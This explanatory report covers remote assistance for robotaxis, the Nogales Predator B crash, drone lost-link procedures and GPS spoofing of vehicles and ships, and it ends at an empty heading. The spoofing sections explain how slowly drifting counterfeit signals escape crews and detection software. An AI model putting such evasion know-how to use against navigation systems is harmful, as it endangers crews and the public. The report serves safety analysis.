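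On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation in October. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

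Austin's school district had counted 19 incidents by then. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district said five of them happened in November, after Waymo reported updating the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times until the company could ensure they obeyed the law.

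NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part the remote assistants play in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. Its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), also requested video of any session connected with an incident. Waymo had until 20 January to reply, and the wrong answer in Austin came eight days before that deadline.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will try to establish what caused the incidents. New software can stop a car from deciding by itself to clear the road for a bus, but it does not correct an agent who gives the wrong answer, so it is important to know how many of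 the later incidents involved an agent. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published that number.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

### Delay and distance

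In his inquiry, Senator Markey criticised Waymo for using assistants abroad, which none of the other six companies did, and for not requiring them to hold a US driving licence. He argued that distance makes delays and interruptions more likely. The table gives the one-way delays that the companies reported and how far a car travels in that time at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second).

| Company | Typical delay | Distance at 35 mph | Worst case |
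|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 1.6 to 2.2 m | 500 ms (7.8 m) |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | 2.3 m | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m | Not published |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | 3.9 m | Not published |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | 4.7 m | Not published |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | 1.3 m | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | | 333 ms (5.2 m) |
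| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | | Not published |

With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a child who steps into the road appears on a remote driver's screen after the car has gone 3.9 metres. The brake command takes another 250 milliseconds to reach the car, so the car covers 7.8 metres before it starts to slow, plus whatever it travels while the driver reacts. Steering is also harder, because the driver keeps correcting for a position the car has already left. The inquiry cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The inquiry found no research on how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

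A stopped car travels no distance while it waits for advice. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, using an agent abroad adds about 0.2 seconds of round-trip delay. The advice can still go out of date, for example if a school bus puts out its stop arm after the car has sent the image, but most of that risk comes from the seconds the agent spends looking and answering. To control it, a company could have its cars discard any answer older than a set limit, or check the scene again before moving.

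The agent involved in the Austin error was in Michigan, so being overseas cannot explain it. A slow connection does not seem to explain it either. The bus already had its signals on when the Waymo stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so an image a second or two old should have shown much the same scene.

McNamara says that the network route affects delay more than distance does, and that Waymo's two US centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The Senate inquiry notes that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer than the US delay. Both are right, but the difference is too small to matter much for a question involving a stopped car. The security of overseas staff is a separate issue.

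A complete loss of connection is more dangerous than a short delay. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a connection reliable enough for safety to depend on it. Companies that use remote assistance say the safety of their vehicles doesn't depend on the connection. Interiano, of the driverless-truck company Aurora, wrote that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can also find a place to pull over. Pulling over is easier for one car on a quiet road than for many cars in a traffic jam.

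### When many cars ask at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution that Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but that a sudden rise in requests had created a backlog, leaving some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion. The outage had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some of the stalled cars may have had trouble reaching an agent. Waymo suspended the service, directed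 the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

A rough calculation suggests that the average workload was not the problem. If Waymo had 70 agents on duty, as it did two months later, and all 7,000 crossings needed an answer, each agent would have handled an average of 100.

| Agent's time per request | Time for 70 agents to answer 7,000 requests |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes |
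| 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 5 hours |

Seventy people could probably have handled requests spread over a long outage, but these came in a rush. A car waiting for an answer also blocks the cars behind it, and some of those then need help too. The total also leaves out cars that asked for help and never got across. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times.

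One person can serve 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. On an ordinary day they mostly do, because their problems are unrelated, such as a double-parked van in Phoenix and roadworks in Austin. But a power cut, flood or earthquake gives every car in a city the same problem within the same few minutes. Blocked streets also do the most harm at these times, because fire engines and ambulances need them.

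Each agent could do their job well and the jam could still remain. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Someone had to free them in the right order, which is hard when each agent handles one car at a time and then moves on to an unrelated one. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

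Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means humans check fewer crossings. Little is lost if the checks were mostly unnecessary, but Waymo has not said how often an agent told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone.

Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told the Senate inquiry that it tracks how busy its assistants are and can respond by putting fewer robotaxis on the road, bringing in more staff or moving work to another centre. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, said the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

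The fleet has grown since then. An April 2026 recall covered 3,791 cars, according to NHTSA, and Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000. At one agent for every 43 cars, Waymo would then need about 470 agents on duty. McNamara expects to need proportionally fewer, because the cars send fewer help requests per mile as the software improves. Having fewer agents per car could leave Waymo with less spare capacity in an emergency.

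Police often direct traffic by hand when the lights fail, and Waymo's cars have had difficulty with that too. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over how it behaved in closed freeway lanes and at junctions where someone was directing traffic. California had banned the cars from its freeways earlier that month, and Waymo then took them off freeways nationwide. In one incident, a Waymo tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. It is unclear whether the Waymo had sent a request for help.

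### How often Waymo's cars crash

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers do. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's own figures are more favourable and cover more driving. In September 2026 it reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026), a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026).

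If 841 is 82% of the crashes expected from human drivers, the expected total was about 1,026, and Waymo's cars had about 185.

| | Miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, crashes | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 271 million | About 0.7 | About 3.8 | 82% lower |

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. The IIHS rate implies about 64 Waymo crashes. If crashes happen independently, the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, far below the human figure. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), but these are rare enough that a few more could noticeably change that percentage.

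The comparison with human drivers is a bigger source of doubt than chance. The 841 avoided crashes are an estimate, since nobody can observe what human drivers would have done on the same trips. The result depends on matching the roads, the times of day and the kinds of crash counted. Human drivers fail to report some minor crashes, while robotaxi companies must report theirs, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. But the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car would be smaller.

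Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Results also differ between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as the exception. These are reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but only a very large error would erase a gap of two-thirds that an outside body also found.

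Crash rates leave out many of the problems described in this section. The school-bus violations in the recall caused no collisions, and a traffic jam during a power cut does not count as a crash. The rates also measure the software and the assistants together, so they can't show whether the assistants prevent crashes, cause a few, or make little difference.

### Are the assistants drivers?

Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that its assistants provide guidance and do not drive the cars remotely. Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo had denied only full remote control, with a wheel and pedals. He considers someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light to be doing part of the driving, and says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

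Waymo also called the assistant's advice just one additional input to the software. Koopman answered that the accelerator pedal has been one computer input among many for decades, and that nobody doubts the person pressing it is driving.

The standard definitions don't settle the argument, because the Austin exchange fits the one for remote assistance but also seems to fit the one for remote driving. SAE International's definition of remote assistance covers advice to a car that meets a situation it cannot manage. Its definition of remote driving, as Shi and colleagues quote it, is "real-time performance of part or all" of the driving task. That task includes recognising and classifying objects, which seems to cover deciding whether a school bus has its signals on. Waymo can argue that its agents don't work in "real-time", because they take seconds to answer and leave avoiding collisions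 to the car. TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, examined this distinction in 2025 and found that Waymo followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance.

Koopman goes further and suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help. The Level 2 label fits less well, because a Level 2 driver supervises constantly, while a Waymo agent cannot brake the car and sees the road only after the car sends a request. An agent who answered "No" and then noticed the stop arms might have had no way to stop the car in time.

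His broader argument is stronger. In Austin the car was stationary, and a one-word answer from a remote assistant led it to pass the bus. If the assistant counts as a driver, regulators have to decide what licence they need, which state's or country's rules apply to them and who is responsible when they are wrong. If the assistant is only an adviser, those questions apply to Waymo instead. Koopman says regulators should ask whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. To judge the assistant's part, regulators would need to know how often assistants give wrong answers and how often the cars act on them. Waymo audits its assistants' work but has published neither figure.

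## The Predator B crash at Nogales

Unlike a robotaxi, which can usually stop and wait for advice, an aircraft has to keep flying while its remote pilot works out what is wrong. On 25 April 2006 the crew of a US border-patrol drone in Arizona accidentally cut the fuel to its engine. They did not understand why it was losing altitude, and two minutes later they switched off their radio link to it. The drone glided into a hillside near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody. The crash was the first drone accident the NTSB investigated.

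The aircraft was a Predator B, with a single turboprop engine, a 66-foot wingspan and a maximum weight of 10,000 pounds. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned it, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. The US Air Force also flies this type, which it calls the MQ-9 Reaper.

### One lever with two jobs

The crew worked in a ground control station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could move to the camera console and fly from there. Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on whether the console was being used to fly the aircraft or run the camera.

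| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so switching control to their console would stop the engine unless someone moved the lever forward first. The checklist required a pilot in each seat, and the pilot had to match the levers before switching. But CBP's procedures let an avionics technician take the second seat and help with the checklist.

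The pilot began his second shift of the night at 3:00 a.m. When his console later froze, he moved to the camera console without using the checklist, because he was in a hurry. The technician did not take the second seat. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) lists the times of the events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | The pilot switches control to the camera console |
| 3:32:58 | The lever is in the fuel cut-off position |
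| 3:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on a lower display |
| 3:34:11 | The aircraft turns left |
| 3:35:03 | The station loses all data and video |
| 3:40 | The pilot tells air traffic control that the link is lost |
| About 3:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |
| 6:30 | Searchers find the wreckage |

The pilot saw that the aircraft was not holding its altitude but did not know why. He and the technician thought the second console might have frozen too, though it was working. The technician then cut the power to the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its automatic lost-link routine. Each man later said that cutting the power was his own idea. An instructor arrived soon afterwards and saw that the levers on the console were set wrongly, but by then nobody could contact the aircraft.

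The crew had enough height to recover. If the aircraft started at its assigned 15,000 feet and sank steadily, it was losing about 660 feet a minute and had lost only about 1,400 feet when the crew cut the link. The NTSB judged that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. In 2004 the crew of a similar General Atomics aircraft, flying for the US Coast Guard, cut the fuel in the same way and restarted the engine. The pilot at Nogales had working control for two minutes and noticed that something was wrong, but did not know why.

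### What the pilot could not hear

A remotely piloted aircraft's control station is part of the aircraft, and a flaw in its layout can cause a crash, just as a flaw in the engine can. The pilot in the Nogales crash could learn of the engine failure only from displays and alarms, whereas a pilot on board would almost certainly have heard the engine run down and felt the aircraft slow.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, explains why these warnings did not work. The upper display normally shows engine readings, which turn red when they fall too low. The camera console did not usually show them because camera operators don't need them, so they were missing after the switch. The engine-out warning appeared within four seconds, but on a lower display crowded with other highlighted warnings in no order of urgency. The station used the same tone for every fault, and the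 technician who heard it thought it meant a lost satellite connection.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. CBP had verbally approved the pilot on condition that an instructor was in the control station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp, and the pilot had to phone him. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which had no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training records showed no specific practice in switching consoles.

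The checklist was a weak defence because the design depended on someone remembering one lever during an emergency. If the station had blocked the transfer of control while the levers were in different positions, the pilot's haste would have done no harm. Even a better-trained pilot might have skipped the checklist on another night.

One log had recorded 16 console lockups like this one since December 2005, and crews usually cleared them by restarting the system. The consoles had locked up twice before take-off on the day of the flight. A technician got the system working by swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles, but the NTSB warned that this could move an unresolved fault to the backup. Its chairman, Mark Rosenker, said that nobody would tolerate such lockups in the cockpit of a crewed aircraft, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Cites Wide Range of Safety Issues in First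 Investigation*.

The certification that crewed aircraft go through might have caught these problems. CBP could not certify that its drone was airworthy, and the FAA temporarily waived the requirement, citing national security and past experience with similar drones. Because this was a government flight, the FAA also had little authority over pilot training and maintenance. CBP had to regulate itself, but it lacked the engineering staff to do so and had not required General Atomics to do a full safety assessment.

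### What the aircraft did without a link

When a Predator B loses its link, it follows a route the crew has stored on board. It turns to a preset heading, climbs at full power for 51 seconds unless it is already high enough, and flies to a point 2.5 nautical miles away. From there it follows a loop of stored locations and altitudes until someone restores the link.

The pilot at Nogales expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet, but another pilot had set its lost-link altitude to 9,000 feet before the flight. Nobody increased it when the aircraft moved to an area where it had to fly higher. The aircraft could therefore have left the airspace the FAA had restricted for it, between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, even with a working engine. The NTSB found that pilots did not understand this setting or know what path the aircraft would first take.

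With no engine power, the aircraft started on its route but kept descending until the ground station lost line of sight to it. It was running on its battery, so it shut down some equipment to save electricity, including the backup satellite link and the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control. The automatic ignition system, which could have helped restart the engine, also depended on the satellite equipment.

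The NTSB sent a companion letter to the FAA, also titled *Safety Recommendation* (2007), about what happened in air traffic control. Controllers expected the drone to fly back to its base, as it had in earlier lost-link events, but CBP had changed the stored route without telling them. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, and for nearly three hours the controllers did not know where the aircraft was. Their centre's manager did not file an accident report because nobody had boarded the aircraft. At the time, international and US definitions of an aircraft accident required someone to have boarded. The US definition now covers uncrewed aircraft.

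Operators can choose among four basic lost-link procedures, often in combination.

| Procedure | What the aircraft does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies a stored route towards its base | The route or altitude is out of date, controllers expect a different route, or false signals mislead the navigation |
| Loiter | Circles until the link comes back | The fault cannot be repaired before the fuel runs out, or the circle is out of radio range |
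| Land | Lands itself at a chosen airfield | The aircraft has no automatic landing system, the weather is bad, or something is blocking the runway |
| Terminate | Crashes deliberately in an empty area | The aircraft cannot reach the area, people have moved into it, or a false alarm destroys a sound aircraft |

Under CBP's permit from the FAA, a drone that lost its link was to circle for 30 minutes, move to the next holding point towards its base, and repeat this until it reached restricted airspace. But the Predator B could not land without a link, so if the crew never restored contact, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along its route.

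The choice of route therefore affected public safety. A contractor picked the route's points from satellite images on a website, some up to three years old, and CBP checked them against the same website. Neither used another method to confirm that the points were clear of populated areas.

These procedures also assume that the aircraft can still fly properly. When the engine stopped at Nogales, the aircraft lost its ability to climb, its satellite link and its transponder together. A designer who treats such failures as independent will underestimate the chance of them all happening at once.

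### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. It asked CBP to have General Atomics prevent accidental engine shutdowns and make warnings clear and prioritised. It also asked for a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link, lost-link routes that kept people on the ground safe, better emergency training and a backup pilot. It asked CBP to find and fix the cause of the lockups. It asked the FAA to ensure that drones' transponders kept working on battery power, apply existing emergency procedures to drones and require operators to report malfunctions.

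Another CBP Predator B had a lockup in November 2006 during an experimental flight, and the pilot ordered the aircraft home. During landing, a camera fault changed the pilot's view, and the pilot steered off the side of the runway. General Atomics had meanwhile proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. A year later, the NTSB still could not assess the change because neither the company nor CBP had released the details.

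Concannon and Worrells asked drone crews in 2012 how much things had improved, as reported in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*. They received 39 usable replies from a population of fewer than 100 pilots and sensor operators working for CBP or its contractors.

| Statement | Agreed, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| After a lost link, the aircraft will go to a safe zone for flight termination | 39 |
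| The transponder keeps working if the engine stops | 37 |
| Measures are in place to prevent accidental engine shutdown | 34 |
| The engine can restart without a link to the ground | 32 |
| Visual warnings of critical faults are adequate | 28 |
| The organisation has taken adequate steps to fix the causes of lockups | 28 |
| A backup pilot is readily available | 26 |
| Audible warnings of critical faults are adequate | 24 |
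| The controls reflect modern human-factors design | 13 |
| The organisation records all control-station phone calls | 4 |

Crews' opinions do not prove that the problems were fixed. Concannon worked for General Atomics, which makes the unfavourable answers more credible. Fifteen of the 39 respondents would not say that the audible warnings were adequate, six years after a technician had misinterpreted one. More than half disagreed that the controls reflected modern human-factors design, which fits equipment to the people who use it. The changes appear to have removed the particular hazard at Nogales more successfully than they improved the station as a whole.

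### Whether remotely piloted aircraft crash more often

The US Air Force has the best long-run figures. It classifies an accident as a "Class A" mishap if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or does more than $2.5 million of damage. The damage threshold was lower in earlier years, so comparisons over time are approximate. The table shows Class A flight mishaps per 100,000 flying hours.

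| Fiscal year | Remotely piloted | Crewed |
|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | 6.6 (MQ-1 only) | 0.80 |
| 2021 | 1.96 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 2.91 | 1.18 |

The rate for the MQ-1, the older Predator, comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, which quotes an officer named Montgomery. His comments are undated, but the flying hours he mentions suggest about 2009. The crewed figure for that year is the Air Force's overall rate, from the magazine's *USAF's Flying Mishap Rate Is Down*. It appears to leave out drones. The later rates come from Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022) and *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024).

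The rate of the worst accidents was about eight times as high for remotely piloted aircraft as for crewed aircraft around 2009, and about two and a half times as high in 2023, the latest year with separate published rates for the two groups. Class A mishaps across all Air Force aircraft fell in 2025 to their lowest number in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

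Mishap records varied a good deal between aircraft types. The MQ-9 had four Class A mishaps in 292,000 flight hours in 2017, or 1.4 per 100,000 hours, its best year up to then, according to *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (Air Force Times, 2018). With so few accidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.5. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone, had only one Class A mishap between 2012 and 2017.

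Part of the gap comes from the aircraft themselves. The MQ-1 and MQ-9 have one engine, while many crewed Air Force aircraft have two or four. One MQ-9 fell into the Mediterranean after its propeller came off, which a pilot on board could not have fixed. Investigators pointed to a ring with a history of wear and failure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. The F-16, which also has one engine, may be a fairer comparison. In 2011 Air Force drones had 3.8 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, which an Air Force analyst said was lower than the F-16's rate, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*.

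New aircraft also tend to crash more until designers fix their faults and crews gain experience. All three drone types entered service with high crash rates that fell sharply as flying hours rose. Montgomery said the MQ-1's rate was falling faster than the F-16's had at the same stage. He also thought it unfair to call the Predator's rate high, because a small fleet was flying so much. Heavy flying explains the number of crashes, but not the high rate per hour.

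The type of mission can raise or lower mishap rates. A drone that stays up for 14 hours makes far fewer take-offs and landings per hour than a training jet, which should lower its rate. But commanders may send drones where they would not risk a crew. Mishap rates also leave out aircraft that an enemy shoots down.

The Air Force can accept the loss of a drone more easily than that of a crewed aircraft because a drone is cheaper and carries nobody. The figures for less serious accidents give some indication of how much this matters. In 2023, the criteria for a Class B mishap included damage of between $600,000 and $2.5 million.

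| 2023, per 100,000 flying hours | Remotely piloted | Crewed |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2.91 | 1.18 |
| Class B | 0.23 | 1.95 |
| Total | 3.14 | 3.13 |

The totals are almost the same, but 93% of the drones' serious mishaps were in the worst category, compared with 38% for crewed aircraft. Pilots on board may bring home damaged aircraft that a remote pilot would have lost, or drones may have just as many minor accidents but with parts too cheap for the repairs to reach $600,000. The totals cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only one year.

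Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), in *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, examined 221 US military drone mishaps over ten years and found human factors in 133 of them, or 60%. The other 88 suggest that better pilots and consoles would not have prevented every loss. But not all of the 133 were caused by pilot carelessness alone. By the same method, the Nogales crash would count as one involving human factors, although it began with a frozen console and a lever designed to do two jobs.

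## False navigation signals and remote break-ins

The crew at Nogales lost their aircraft by accident, but an attacker could deliberately cause a similar loss by sending a vehicle false signals about its position or by breaking into the data connection that carries its commands. A person on board makes such attacks harder only if that person can tell that something is wrong and still has controls the attacker cannot reach.

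GPS receivers calculate their position from faint satellite signals. Jamming drowns these signals out, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver keeps reporting a position, but a false one. The US military encrypts its own GPS signals, but the civil signals that most ships, aircraft and cars use have no built-in protection against forgery.

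### A drone, a yacht and a disputed capture

In June 2012 Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, and his students hijacked a small helicopter drone at a US missile range with the government's permission. The $80,000 drone, a model that police forces use, was hovering 50 feet above the desert. Counterfeit navigation signals from half a mile away made it appear to be rising, so its flight software put it into a dive. A safety pilot took manual control about 10 feet from the ground, Humphreys told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives the following month.

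The safety pilot could save the drone because manual control did not depend on the false position. Someone watching only the reported position would probably have thought the drone was holding its height or climbing while it dived. The drone's altimeter did not prevent the dive, and neither did its GPS receiver's standard check, which discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the rest. The check failed because the counterfeit signals were all consistent with one another.

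The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, told the subcommittee that spoofing a drone in real conditions would be much harder than spoofing one that hovered near the ground in a controlled test. That is fair, since an attacker would have to find and track a moving aircraft. AUVSI also pointed out that a trained professional is always at the controls, but this helps only if the professional can see that something is wrong.

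Iran says it had already used spoofing to capture a much more advanced aircraft, an RQ-170 surveillance drone operated by the CIA. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, reports that Iran displayed the drone in December 2011 with only minor damage to the undercarriage. Its condition suggests a fairly controlled landing but does not show who or what controlled it. US officials blamed a malfunction. AUVSI's statement adds a reason to doubt Iran's account, because the US military had required newly acquired drones to have receivers for encrypted signals since October 2006. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* treats the account as unproven. The 2012 test showed that spoofing can bring down a civilian drone, which makes Iran's account more plausible but does not confirm it.

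In June 2013 Humphreys's team also sent false navigation signals to a vessel with a full crew, the 65-metre yacht *White Rose of Drachs*, at the invitation of its owner or captain. The yacht's reported position drifted slowly sideways, as if a current were pushing it. The crew steered back towards the planned line, but each correction took the yacht further from it. *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (UT Austin News, 2013) reports that the yacht ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres away. The electronic chart still displayed a straight course, and no alarm sounded.

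Humphreys said that everyone on board could feel the yacht turn, but the crew had ordered the turns themselves and so had no reason to find them suspicious. The captain had also agreed to the test and was steering by the displayed position as part of it. The experiment therefore shows how convincing the displays were, but not whether an unsuspecting crew would have checked anything besides the displays and noticed the deception.

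Humphreys told the subcommittee that crewed aircraft were somewhat harder to spoof than civilian drones. Crewed aircraft had better motion sensors and still carried equipment for navigating by older ground beacons, whose signals are stronger, so pilots could check their GPS position against the beacons. An uncrewed aircraft could carry both, but a person or a computer would still have to compare the positions. He warned that pilots might not notice an error that built up gradually.

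### What a ship's crew can check

A ship's officers have several ways to find their position, or at least to test it, without relying on GPS.

| Check | What it can reveal | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| View from the bridge | A missing buoy, an unexpected coast, breaking waves | Nothing is in sight, or the crew explain the mismatch away |
| Radar compared with the chart | A coastline or buoy in the wrong place | Land is out of range, or tides and coarse charts cause mismatches anyway |
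| Radar compared with other ships' reported positions | Ships that are not where they report being | Those ships may be receiving the same false signals |
| Echo sounder | A depth that does not match the chart | It measures the depth below the ship, not ahead of it |
| Dead reckoning | A position that does not fit the ship's speed and heading | A slow error looks like a current |

Dead reckoning means estimating a position from the last known one, using compass heading and speed through the water. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys tested software that compares this estimate with GPS, running it on the yacht's recordings with five different starting times. The software never detected the slow drift before the yacht was 200 metres off course. When the team made the drift faster and more obvious, the software detected it within a looser limit of 700 metres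 in four of the five runs.

The software works better when the ship has more room to stray from its planned track. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that a well-disguised attack would escape detection more than 90% of the time if the ship had to stay within 400 metres of that track. If the ship had 7 kilometres to spare, the software would almost always detect the attack in time. Dead reckoning therefore works best on the open sea. Near a coast, where a few hundred metres can matter, the ship depends more on radar and its crew's eyesight, neither of which can detect a submerged rock.

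Crews often skip these checks because GPS is nearly always right. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, and the crew did not notice. By the time the ship neared Nantucket, it was 31 kilometres off course. The crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. They still trusted the display after a lookout saw blue and white water ahead, and the ship ran aground minutes later.

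The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had the same kind of evidence as a crew whose GPS was being spoofed, although nobody had attacked the ship. Shipbuilders later made the loss of GPS signals more obvious on the bridge and fitted spare receivers as standard. Neither change helps much against spoofing, because the signals do not disappear and the spare receiver picks up the same false ones.

Crude interference is easier to notice. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, radioed the port's traffic service that their GPS had failed. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. All the affected ships reached port safely, in clear weather (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*). The cause was probably a US military test. The crews responded well, but software could also have rejected the 100-knot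 reading.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The *MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship, ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025 while sailing from Sudan. Nobody was hurt. Schuler (2025) reported in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* that two maritime data companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, blamed false GPS signals.

A British naval service that relays warnings to merchant ships had reported interference in the Red Sea the day before. Ships had lost reliable navigation for several hours and had to use backup methods, according to a message from the EU's naval mission, EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025). *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) documents the same pattern of false positions at the same place in January 2025. The ship's officers could therefore have known about the danger, though nobody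 has published what they knew.

The shipping company MSC has not confirmed the cause of the grounding, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Pole Star relied on the positions the ship broadcast to other vessels. These are good evidence that the ship's receiver was producing false positions, but they cannot show what the officers were looking at or what else they checked.

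Pole Star's Steve Bomgardner called the interference "unsophisticated", which makes the grounding more puzzling. Windward found that false positions in early 2025 jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres. An officer whose chart suddenly shows the ship on another continent knows that the GPS is wrong. If that happened here, the officers failed to navigate safely without GPS, and practice in navigating without it would help. If the error was small enough to look plausible, they may never have noticed it, and better alarms would help.

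Most ships that encounter interference do not run aground. Windward counted more than 180 affected ships in the Red Sea area in the first three months of 2025. Raymaker and colleagues examined the broadcasts of over 367,000 vessels worldwide from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They found 31 areas with persistent false positions and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 of them.

Their survey would have missed an attack like the one on the yacht. To avoid false alarms, they looked for deviations of more than 5 kilometres, impossible speeds and positions on land, and counted only disturbances that affected several ships at once. A single ship led a few hundred metres off course would have passed as normal. The survey is therefore little help in estimating how common subtle attacks are, and crews are least likely to catch those.

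### When a driver loses the controls

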